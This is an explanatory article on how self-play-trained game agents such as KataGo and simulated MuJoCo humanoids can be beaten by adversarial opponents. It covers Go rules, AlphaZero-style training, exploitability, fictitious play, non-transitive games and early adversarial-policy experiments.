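# How self-play-trained game agents lose to simple adversarial opponents

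## Go, self-play and what it means to be exploitable

In self-play, a game-playing program learns from games against current or past copies of itself. It needs the rules of the game but no human games to imitate, and it has produced programs that play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. An agent trained this way has shown its strength mainly against the opponents that trained alongside it, known as a co-evolving population. From 2022 onwards, researchers repeatedly beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far above the level of human professionals, with opponents that amateurs can defeat. KataGo can be this strong and still lose to them because of some details of Go and of the training, and because beating many opponents is different from being safe against all of them.

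### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. On each turn a player either places one stone on an empty intersection, called a point, or passes. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured. Go has several rule sets. The most important one for computer Go, by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, has ten short clauses, listed on the page *The game of Go*.

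Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (diagonals do not count) form a connected group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties. A single stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. Connected stones share their liberties, so when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group is removed from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari.

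After placing a stone, a player first removes any enemy groups without liberties and only then any of their own. Suppose White has surrounded a Black group that encloses one empty point, called an "eye". While Black still has liberties on the outside, a White stone placed in the eye has no liberties and captures nothing, so White has to remove it. Once White has filled those outside liberties, the eye is Black's last liberty, and a White stone there captures the group. White cannot capture a group with two separate eyes this way, because one move cannot fill both. A group that can make two eyes whatever the opponent does is alive. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

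Often two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes and have hemmed each other in. The players are then in a capturing race, in which each tries to fill the other's liberties first. In the simplest case, if each group has four liberties, the player to move wins. If one has four and the other five, the group with five wins even if the other side moves first. A player who miscounts by one can lose the whole group. Some races end in a standoff called seki, in which neither player can fill a shared liberty without losing their own stones, so both groups stay on the board.

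Some captures could repeat forever, with each side retaking a single stone. The superko rule prevents this by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Tromp and Taylor's rules use positional superko, which compares only the stones on the board. Under situational superko, a repeat counts only if the same player is also to move (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*).

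Two passes in a row end the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, each player gets one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty intersection that connects, directly or through other empty intersections, only to their stones. White usually also receives komi, a fixed bonus for moving second that includes a half point to prevent ties. A much weaker player takes Black and may receive handicap stones, which amount to several Black moves in a row before White's first.

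People seldom play a game of Go to the very end. They pass, agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count. The strict computer version, Tromp-Taylor rules, has no step for agreeing on dead stones, and this can change the score a lot. Suppose Black has surrounded ten points and White has one hopeless stone inside. Two people would remove the stone and give Black all ten points. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the nine empty points count for neither player because the area touches both colours, and White gets one point for the stone. To keep all ten points, Black has to spend moves capturing the stone before passing.

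KataGo's version softens this slightly by removing enemy stones from "pass-alive" territory, roughly the area inside groups that would survive even if the opponent could move any number of times in a row. To qualify, an area can have at most one point that doesn't touch the safe stones around it, so a wide, loosely surrounded territory fails and a stray enemy stone there still distorts the score.

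### Learning the game from itself

Most strong Go programs since 2017 use the method of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero is built around a neural network with two outputs. Given a board position, the policy head produces a probability for every legal move, and the value head produces a single number that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

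To choose a move, the program does not simply take the policy head's favourite. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the result goes into the running averages of all the moves that led there. On the way down, the walk picks at each step the move $c$ with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the score for KataGo as

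$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

$V(c)$ is the average value found so far below the move, $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for it, and $N(c)$ is the number of simulations that have gone through it. The first term favours moves that look good so far, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability but few simulations.

In an invented example, a search has run 63 simulations. Of these, 60 went to move A, which has an average value of 0.6 and a policy probability of 0.5, and 3 went to move B, which has a value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.1. A scores about 0.67 and B about 0.72, so the search tries B next even though its average value is lower. If the policy head instead gave B a probability of 0.001, B's score would drop to about 0.50, and if the values stayed the same, the search would not return to B until it had run about 136,000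 simulations. Search can correct the network's mistakes, but the network determines where the search looks, so a move it rates as nearly impossible may go unexamined for a very long time.

Visits measure search effort by counting the positions a program examines before each move. Papers also use the terms "simulations" and "playouts", with small differences in counting. With one visit, there is no search, and the program chooses its move using only the policy head. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. More visits generally make a program stronger without any change to the network, so a claim about a program's strength means little without the number of visits.

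After the search, the program picks a move with probability proportional to how many simulations went through it. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the outcome $z$: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. The program then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate $v$ towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy head's probabilities $p$ towards the search's distribution over moves, $\pi$. The third term keeps the parameters small. Search usually finds better moves than the raw policy, so training the policy to imitate the search improves it, and the next search starts from a better guess. The updated network then plays the next games. For Go, Silver and colleagues ran this loop over 21 million games.

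Everything the network learns about winning and losing thus comes from positions that its own play reaches. To broaden this range of positions, AlphaZero's designers added random noise to the policy's probabilities at the root of each search, so that the program sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. But the noise only varies the play of a single, constantly updated network and does not introduce an opponent with a different strategy.

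### KataGo

KataGo is David Wu's open-source program of this type, and its trained networks are also free to download. It too began from random play without human games. Its first main run lasted 19 days, used fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Wu estimated that it needed about a fiftieth of the computation of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. Later networks trained for far longer. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) put the total at the equivalent of over 15,000 days on a single V100 processor.

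Part of the saving came from varying how much the program searched during self-play. On a quarter of the turns it searched thoroughly (600 positions at first, later 1,000) and recorded the result for training. On the others it searched at most 100 positions, later 200, so that it could finish more games and collect more outcomes for the value head. Wu also trained the network to predict other things, including the final score and who will own each point at the end. A lost game gives only one bit of information about some two hundred moves, whereas an ownership map shows which region the network misjudged.

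Unlike AlphaZero, KataGo receives some Go knowledge as input. The input marks stones with one, two or three liberties, and stones that the opponent can capture in a "ladder", a chain of forced ataris. The network has to compute higher liberty counts itself. The body of the network consists mostly of convolutions, operations that combine each point with its immediate neighbours, so information crosses the board gradually, layer by layer. Wu added layers that take averages and maxima over the whole board so that distant parts can influence one another.

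The program also varied the rules and komi at random between training games and gave the current settings to the network, so that a single network could play under many rule sets. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo under the modified Tromp-Taylor rules because these were the most common setting in training, and KataGo should therefore be strongest under them.

In KataGo's original run, a new network took over the self-play games only if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one. During training, "strong" therefore meant able to at least match the previous network. Wu also tested the finished networks against the open-source programs ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, but both had also learned Go by self-play in the AlphaZero manner.

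### Best responses and exploitability

Game theory offers a standard of strength that does not depend on a particular set of opponents. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy specifies a move, or probabilities over moves, for every situation a player can face. The average payoff of strategy $a$ against strategy $b$ is written $u(a, b)$, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A best response to $b$ is a strategy $a$ that maximizes $u(a, b)$.

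A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff, called the value of the game, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that value against any opponent. When both players have the same options, the value is zero. Go is asymmetric because Black moves first, but becomes symmetric if a coin toss decides who plays Black.

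For a symmetric game of value zero, the exploitability of an agent with strategy $\pi$ is the highest average payoff that any opponent can obtain against it:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi)$$

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version. Exploitability is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against a best response, calculated for each player's seat and then averaged. This equals the formula above when the value is zero and both seats use the same strategy.

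Rock-paper-scissors illustrates exploitability. Each row of the table lists what an opponent earns on average with each choice. The largest entry in a row is the exploitability, because an opponent who mixes choices earns an average of the three entries, which can't exceed the largest.

| Agent | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
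| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against the agent that always plays rock, paper wins every round. Against the even mix, paper wins, draws and loses a third of the time each, for an average score of zero, and rock and scissors do the same. But the even mix never profits from a bad opponent either, and only breaks even with the agent that always plays rock. In a tournament full of scissors players, the rock player would finish first by a wide margin, and the even mix, though unexploitable, would finish in the middle.

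Match results mislead when a game is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess and Go, place every player on a single scale, so they cannot represent such a loop. Timbers and colleagues add that even the order of a ranking can change depending on which agents take part.

Nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program, because an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about 10^14 decision points. They put the number for Go at about 10^170.

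What one can do is search for a good response instead of the best one. If the agent's strategy stays fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and the two-player game turns into a problem for a single learner, which ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can tackle. Whatever strategy $a$ the learner finds is one of the strategies over which the maximum runs, so

$$u(a, \pi) \le \text{exploitability}(\pi)$$

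A trained opponent that wins three quarters of its games, for instance, earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, so the agent's exploitability is at least 0.5. This is only a lower bound. If the opponent fails to beat the agent, the agent may be sound, or the opponent may have been too weak or its training may have stopped too early.

A program can be highly exploitable and still play well. If a Go program always answers the same position with the same move, a single losing sequence makes it maximally exploitable, because an opponent who knows the sequence can repeat it in every game. Timbers and colleagues give an example from chess, where a strong player with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest looking at how much training it takes to find the exploit. This seems more useful for Go, since perfect play is out of reach and every program presumably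 has some losing line.

### The attacker's position

An adversarial policy, or adversary, is an agent trained to make one particular opponent lose by legal play. It need not play the game well. The opponent, called the victim, is already trained, and its strategy stays fixed during the attack. Much of the earlier research on attacking learned agents altered what the agent observes, for example by changing a few pixels of an image. An adversary in Go can only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

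Wang and colleagues allow the attacker one advantage, which they call gray-box access. The attacker can feed any position into the victim's network and read the outputs, but cannot see the weights, the numbers inside the network. This rules out the most direct mathematical attack, which traces how each weight contributes to a mistake and works backwards. The attacker can still predict the victim's replies and practise against a copy for as long as its resources allow. The assumption is modest for an open-source program like KataGo, which anybody can download, weights included. A commercial Go program running on the attacker's own computer gives something similar to gray-box access.

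The assumption that the victim is fixed is more debatable. A human professional who lost the same way three times would change something, but the victim never does. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that deployed systems commonly run with static weights, which is how people use a downloaded Go program. A successful attack therefore reveals a weakness in one trained agent as it stands, but doesn't show whether further training would remove it.

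An adversary can have a high win rate without exploiting its victim. An attacker could train a copy of KataGo for longer than the victim, or let it search more deeply, and win by being better at Go. Wang and colleagues therefore also count the computation the adversary needs in training and in play, and look for a non-transitive loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary.

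## Before 2020: why self-play was expected to remove weaknesses

A loop of that kind seems unlikely given how self-play works. Suppose a program has a bad habit, such as defending a certain kind of group too late. Eventually the equally strong copy it plays against finds the move that punishes the habit, and wins. Training then makes that move more likely, so the habit loses more games. Training also lowers the value estimates of positions that lead to these losses, so the program starts to avoid them. The more games a weakness loses, the more strongly training discourages it. After millions of games, the only weaknesses left should be those that hardly ever lose a game.

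Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They expect self-play to have found most of the easily discovered exploits and made the victim immune to them. They compare this to image recognition, where training a classifier on images altered to fool it is a partly effective defence but takes a lot of computation.

Go also lacks the features that usually make players cycle through strategies. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) points out that cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as rock-paper-scissors and poker. In these games, a player usually has to randomize to avoid being exploited. In Go, players take turns and both see the whole board, so every position has a move that secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent, and a perfect player never needs to randomize.

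### Fictitious play

The optimistic argument also has a theorem behind it. It concerns fictitious play, a procedure that George W. Brown proposed in 1951. Two players play the same game over and over. Before each round, each player works out how often the other has used each strategy so far, and chooses a best response to that average. If $\bar\pi_k$ is a player's average strategy after $k$ rounds and $\beta_{k+1}$ is the new best response, the next average is

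$$\bar\pi_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\pi_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\beta_{k+1}$$

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that these averages converge to optimal strategies in a two-player zero-sum game. (Berger explains in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's process differed slightly from the modern one in the order players update their beliefs.) The theorem covers only the averages, so the latest best response can still be as exploitable in the thousandth round as in the first.

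The table below uses rock-paper-scissors to show the difference between plain self-play and fictitious play. Each new version is a best response to the version just before it in plain self-play, and to the average of all earlier versions in fictitious play. If two responses are equally good, fictitious play uses the one it did not play last.

| Round | Plain self-play: latest version | Its exploitability | Fictitious play: latest response | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
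|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |
| 12 | Scissors | 1 | Paper | 4, 5, 3 | 1/12 |

In rock-paper-scissors, each version of a program trained by plain self-play beats its predecessor, but after three rounds the program is back where it started. Somebody who compared each version only with the last would see steady progress. Fictitious play also cycles through paper, scissors and rock, but the share of each move across all rounds approaches one third. Other tie-breaking rules can slow this convergence. The lecture notes *Fictitious Play* show a run in which the shares have reached 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34, and call the rate of convergence "pretty slow".

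Brown's procedure treats each strategy as one item on a list. A Go strategy specifies a move for every position, so the list would be impossibly long. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) extended the result to games with many moves, where a strategy consists of a separate choice in each situation.

Averaging two such strategies requires weighting each one's choices in a situation by how often it steers there, as well as by its overall weight. Suppose the old average has a weight of 0.9 and steers into a certain situation in 10% of games, while the new response has a weight of 0.1 and always steers there. When the combined player reaches that situation, the chance that it is following the new response is 0.1/(0.09 + 0.1), or about 53%, so the averaged strategy should give the new response's choices that much weight there.

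Their theorem also allows each response to fall short of a true best response by some amount ε, as long as ε shrinks to zero over time. The weight of the newest response also has to shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the weights add up to infinity. Otherwise the average could settle before it reached an equilibrium. Any further disturbances to the average have to die out. Under these conditions, the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

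Heinrich and colleagues also give a reason to think a learning program could keep ε small. The average changes only a little from one round to the next, so a good response to the old average is still fairly good against the new one. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a response that falls 0.1 short of the best will fall at most 0.119 short after an update with weight 0.01. The learner only has to make up that small loss each round. Their program, Fictitious Self-Play, learns the responses by reinforcement learning and trains a second model to imitate its own average behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) reports that a later version with neural networks came close to an equilibrium in Leduc poker, a small test game, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged.

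AlphaZero and KataGo train against the current network rather than the average of all past ones, and people download and play the final network. Nobody can check how close each update comes to a best response. If training never finds some obscure winning line, ε does not shrink to zero and the theorem no longer applies. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) says that self-play can converge in principle if every round yields a best response, but that in practice it may cycle, and it can get stuck even in a transitive game.

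### Cycling and disengagement

How often plain self-play cycles outside rock-paper-scissors seems to depend on the game. Savcı, an independent researcher, compared several kinds of self-play in the preprint *GARIP* (2026). In rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play in small steps ended with an exploitability of 1.999 and fictitious play with 0.0247. The maximum is 2 because Savcı adds up the exploitability of both players.

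For board games, Savcı trained neural networks without search, froze them, and trained a new opponent against each one. The table gives that opponent's win rate, so a lower number means the program was harder to exploit. The last column gives the result for the better of two methods that penalize the network for differing too much from an average or an earlier copy of itself.

| Game | Plain self-play | Fictitious self-play | Self-play tied to its own past |
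|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Othello | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Animal Shogi (a 3 × 4 board) | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Hex | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Savcı's explanation is that plain self-play cycles in Connect Four and Othello but converges in Animal Shogi. In Animal Shogi, the fresh opponent's win rate fell from 0.52 to 0.35 to 0.28 as training went on. It fell only slightly in the other two games, from 0.90 to 0.82 in Connect Four and from 0.97 to 0.93 in Othello. These small declines show that the program remained easy to exploit, but not that it returned to strategies it had used before, since a network that learned too slowly would produce a similar curve. The evidence for cycling is stronger in the Coin Game, a simple two-player test game in which Savcı reports that plain self-play oscillated. Hex provides little evidence either way because no method learned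 to play it robustly.

The fictitious self-play column shows why the theorem should be applied with caution. With neural networks and limited training, playing against the average opponent improved on plain self-play only in Othello. All of these programs are also far weaker than KataGo and play without search, so these results don't establish what happens in Go.

Balduzzi and colleagues had found a clearer failure in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide coins among several areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. The final agent from plain self-play did worse than the output of each of three methods that train against a whole population of earlier agents. But the collection of all the agents produced during self-play slightly outperformed two of those three methods. The final agent therefore lacked some of the useful strategies that had emerged during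 self-play.

None of this was new to researchers in evolutionary computing, who had been evolving competing populations of programs and robots since the 1990s. Balduzzi and colleagues cite Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano's 1998 paper "Coevolving Predator and Prey Robots: Do 'Arms Races' Arise in Artificial Evolution?" Such a race can fail through cycling, when each side loses its defence against an old tactic and the tactic comes back. It can also fail through disengagement, when one side gets so far ahead that it wins every game and the results no longer show which changes to either side are improvements.

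The Elo model gives an idea of how fast the learning signal fades as opponents get weaker. If an agent wins with probability $P$, a small gain in rating raises that probability in proportion to $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 for even opponents, 0.0475 at a 95% win rate and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so the agent learns roughly 250 times less from an opponent it beats 99.9% of the time than from an equal.

Self-play handles disengagement very well, since a copy is always an equal. It has less protection against cycling. The obvious remedy is to keep playing old versions, but in a game like Go most of them are so weak that the games teach very little. (Later systems tackled this with leagues of specialized opponents and with policy-space response oracles, which train each new agent against a chosen mixture of earlier ones.)

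### Rankings and loops

Balduzzi and colleagues trace the trouble to an assumption. Plain self-play takes for granted that if a new version beats the last one, it also beats all the versions before that. The assumption holds in a transitive game, where every player has a rating $f$ and the payoff between two players is simply the difference in their ratings. In a purely cyclic game, every player's wins and losses cancel out over the whole population. They proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part:

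$$u(a,b) = \bigl[f(a) - f(b)\bigr] + c(a,b)$$

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives the construction, in which the rating $f(a)$ is the average payoff of $a$ against the population and the cyclic part $c(a,b)$ is whatever the ratings don't explain. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) notes that the same split works for any table of match results.

Here is an invented example. A champion C beats an amateur A in 95% of games. A trick player T beats C in 95% of games, and A beats T in 95%. A 95% win rate is worth 0.9 on the scale from −1 to 1, so the payoffs to the player in each row are:

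| | Against A | Against C | Against T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| T | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Suppose at first that only A and C exist. Counting a game against itself as 0, C's average payoff is 0.45 and A's is −0.45. The difference is 0.9, which equals C's payoff against A, so the cyclic part is 0. No opponent can do better against C than copy it and break even, so C's exploitability is also 0. Every test that uses only these two players will show a perfect ranking in which C is unbeatable.

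Once T joins, all three players average 0, so the ratings no longer predict any of the results, and the whole game is cyclic. C's exploitability jumps to 0.9, although C has not changed. The equilibrium puts a third on each player, including the amateur, because only the amateur beats T. Balduzzi and colleagues make the general point that a player who seems dominated may always turn out to be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed yet.

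A population in which T is rare is more realistic. If A and C each make up 49.5% of the players and T only 1%, C's rating is about 0.44, A's is −0.44 and T's is 0. These ratings predict that T will lose to C by 0.44 on average, but T wins by 0.9. They still predict the games between A and C almost perfectly.

If self-play training reached T from C, the network would learn to play like T, then lose to A, and the cycle would begin. If training never reached T, it would stop at C, undefeated. Training changes a network in small steps, and a half-learned version of T may well lose to C more often than C's normal play does. In that case, every small step towards T makes the results worse, and training undoes it. Self-play would then still remove any weakness that a copy can find, but this one would remain because no copy finds it.

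### The spinning top

An optimist can reply that loops like this exist only among weak players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes this as a hypothesis about the games that people enjoy playing. It represents a game as a shape, with the weakest strategies at the bottom and the strongest at the top. The width at each height shows how much cycling there is. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to nearly everything. The middle is very wide because there are countless styles of mediocre play, each with its own counter. The shape narrows again towards the top because strong players have fewer weaknesses for a particular style to exploit.

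They proved that the middle of Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, in which each strategy beats the next. The proof uses players who spell out an identification number with their opening moves. Each player reads the other's number, looks up in a table who is supposed to win, and plays to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. On a 19 × 19 board, each player can fill 180 points on their own half in any order, which is enough to send about 1,000 bits. These strategies are too weak for any sensible player to use, so the proof doesn't establish what happens among strong players.

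The authors studied that question experimentally. For most of their games, they collected about 1,000 agents, mainly tree-search programs with different search depths and random seeds, along with some that tried to lose. They then computed an equilibrium for all the agents and put every agent it used in the top layer. They removed those agents, computed a new equilibrium for the rest to find the next layer, and repeated this until none were left. In the invented example, A and C alone form two layers of one player each, but adding T puts all three in a single layer. In the real games, the layers were largest at medium strength and became smaller towards the top. On a 3 × 3 Go board, even some of the strongest layers contained more than one agent.

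They also simulated learning with these agents, starting with a small group of the weakest ones and repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled through strategies in all of these games. Above a certain size, which differed between games, the groups reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. Plain self-play resembles a group of one, so it might be expected to cycle too, but Czarnecki and colleagues argue that tree search and a good network design let a program start high up on the spinning top, where it needs fewer different opponents to keep improving. On this view, a superhuman Go program plays far above the skill levels where strategies cycle.

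The evidence for this is weaker than the picture suggests. The Go experiments used boards of 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 points. More importantly, the search programs in the sample varied in how far they looked ahead, and nobody trained any of them to beat a particular strong opponent. Such a sample was very unlikely to include T, which loses to amateurs and is dangerous only to C. The experiments show that ordinary players of these small games form a ranking near the top, but they provide little evidence about players designed to break that ranking.

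The authors were aware of part of this problem and warn that a learning algorithm told to beat a given set of opponents may do so with a very weak strategy. They also mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. Wang and colleagues took the hypothesis to imply that comparisons involving a program like KataGo should be mostly transitive, but then found a loop that included KataGo.

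### How much a clean record proves

A program's long record without a certain kind of blunder is also evidence that the blunder is rare. Suppose the program has played 10,000 games without making it. If the blunder occurs with probability $p$ in each game and the games are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003. We can therefore be 95% confident that the blunder occurs in at most about 3 in 10,000 games. For $n$ games without the blunder, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so 21 million such games, the number AlphaZero played in training, would lower it to about one in seven million.

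That limit applies only to games drawn the same way as those in the record. Suppose a program always misplays a certain position that comes up in only one of every ten million self-play games. An opponent who has learned to steer the game there nine times out of ten will win about nine games out of ten. The clean record doesn't limit this loss rate, because the opponent is choosing the positions.

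Because the position is so rare, training also does little to correct the weakness. The position would come up about twice in 21 million self-play games, and two losses among so many games would hardly change the network. Doubling the number of games would add only about two more occurrences.

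## 2019–2022: the first opponents trained to exploit self-play agents

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to train such an opponent in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated robots instead of a board game. They froze agents that had learned by self-play and trained a new opponent to beat each one. In two of the four games, the new opponent never stood up.

### The victims

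Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues had trained the victims for short physical contests in the MuJoCo physics simulator (*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, 2017). Each agent controls either a humanoid body with 17 motorized joints or a four-legged "ant" with 8. At every step, its neural network receives the state of the agent's body and the positions of the opponent's joints, then outputs the next movement without a tree search that could catch a mistake.

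Bansal and colleagues first gave the agents points for basic skills such as walking and staying upright, because a humanoid that cannot stand has almost no chance of winning by accident. They phased these points out over the first 10–15% of training. After that, the agents were scored only on the result of the contest, usually 1,000 points for a win and −1,000 for a loss.

In each training game, the agents faced a randomly chosen older version of their opponent, because when they trained against the newest version, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. In humanoid sumo, agents that had trained only against the latest version won 25% of their games against agents trained in other ways, while agents that had trained against versions from the more recent half of training won 63%.

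The agents learned to block, duck and feint. They also seemed robust, since a sumo wrestler stayed on its feet for a while in simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training. But Bansal and colleagues noticed that agents trained for very long became too specialized. They did well against the opponents they had trained against and worse against opponents from a run with a different random seed. Training three agents together in a pool helped the humanoids considerably but made little difference to the ants.

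### Turning a game into a single-agent problem

Freezing the victim makes it part of the adversary's environment. If $s$ is the current state, $a_\alpha$ the adversary's action and $a_\nu$ the victim's action under its fixed policy $\pi_\nu$, then

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

$T$ gives the probabilities of the next state in the original game, and $T_\alpha$ gives them for the adversary alone. In self-play, the opponent changes as the agent learns, so a tactic that works at one point in training may fail later. A frozen victim keeps making the same mistake, so the adversary can learn to exploit it. Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had also been used to train the victims. The adversary started from random behaviour and received a reward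 only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It could observe the victim's actions but nothing inside the victim's network, so it had less access than the gray-box attackers of Go programs.

Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, which took about 8 hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps, so each adversary used between 1.5% and 3% as much experience as its victim. These figures count only one training run. Gleave and colleagues first tried 100 random combinations of training settings, then trained five adversaries per victim and kept the best.

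### Winning from the ground

The table shows the three contests between humanoids. The "ordinary" opponents are the ones that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play.

| Game | Goal | What the adversary did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it | As the blocker, lay on the ground in a contorted position | Won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker |
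| Kick and Defend | A kicker tries to score a penalty against a goalkeeper | As the goalkeeper, never stood up | Beat the median victim more often than the best ordinary goalkeeper did |
| Sumo | Stay standing until the other player falls | Knelt in the middle of the ring | One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Win rates against the other two were 62% and 45% |

In You Shall Not Pass, the runner fell over without the adversary touching it. In sumo, the adversary knelt, because a player that lies down loses at once. This approach was much less reliable in sumo, and ordinary opponents did better than the adversary against two of the three victims. The adversary did poorly in a fourth contest, sumo between ants.

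The victims had probably met few opponents that behaved like this, because the original training rewarded opponents for staying upright. A blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was still standing at the end and nothing if it was on the ground, even though lying down would have stopped the runner more often. Goalkeepers also received a bonus for standing. A stopped runner lost 1,000 points whether or not the blocker was standing, so falling over in front of a prone blocker was still a failure under the runner's own training rewards.

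If the runner and its ordinary blocker had reached a Nash equilibrium, no other blocker could have won more than 47% of games against that runner. The adversary won 86%, so they had not reached one. Gleave and colleagues add that self-play may still have reached a local equilibrium, in which neither side gains from a small change of strategy. Their adversary began with random behaviour, far from anything the ordinary blocker did, so it did not have to reach its winning strategy through a series of small improvements to the ordinary blocker's.

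### Why the victims fell

To test whether these agents lost because any strange opponent would confuse them, Gleave and colleagues used one opponent that moved at random and one that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. They won as many as 30–50% in Kick and Defend, so a trained adversary's high win rate means less in that game.

An experiment with a blinded victim indicates that the adversary won through what the victim observed, rather than by getting in the way. The researchers blinded the victim, a runner, by replacing the opponent's position in its input with a constant, typical starting position. The opponent could still physically obstruct the runner. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but won 99% of games against the adversary.

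The results for the two runners are also non-transitive, since the one that does better against the ordinary blocker does far worse against the adversary. Extra information can hurt a trained network because an opponent can manipulate each additional input. In theory, it never hurts an ideal decision-maker, who can ignore it.

Gleave and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings of the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the network's internal activity during games against an ordinary opponent, then measured how unusual the activity was against other opponents. The adversary produced the most unusual activity, but the random opponent produced activity almost as unusual and hardly ever won in two of the games. The adversary therefore had to find the particular unfamiliar positions that made the victims move badly, because unfamiliar input alone was not enough to beat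 them.

Gleave and colleagues also suspected that a victim becomes more vulnerable as the adversary controls more of its input, as some work on image classifiers had suggested. Their sumo results fit this: the attack worked at least in part with humanoids, where the opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the input, but not with ants, where they take up 15. This is weak evidence because it compares only two bodies. Ants are also much harder to topple, so an attack that works by making the victim fall should do worse against them regardless of how much of the input the adversary controls. Bansal and colleagues observed that an ant moving at random can still be a good opponent in a small ring, while a humanoid moving at random falls within a few steps.

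### Retraining the victim and attacking it again

The obvious defence is to continue training the victim against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. When the researchers mixed both opponents at random during retraining, the runner resisted the adversary about as well and kept most of its old skill, although the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

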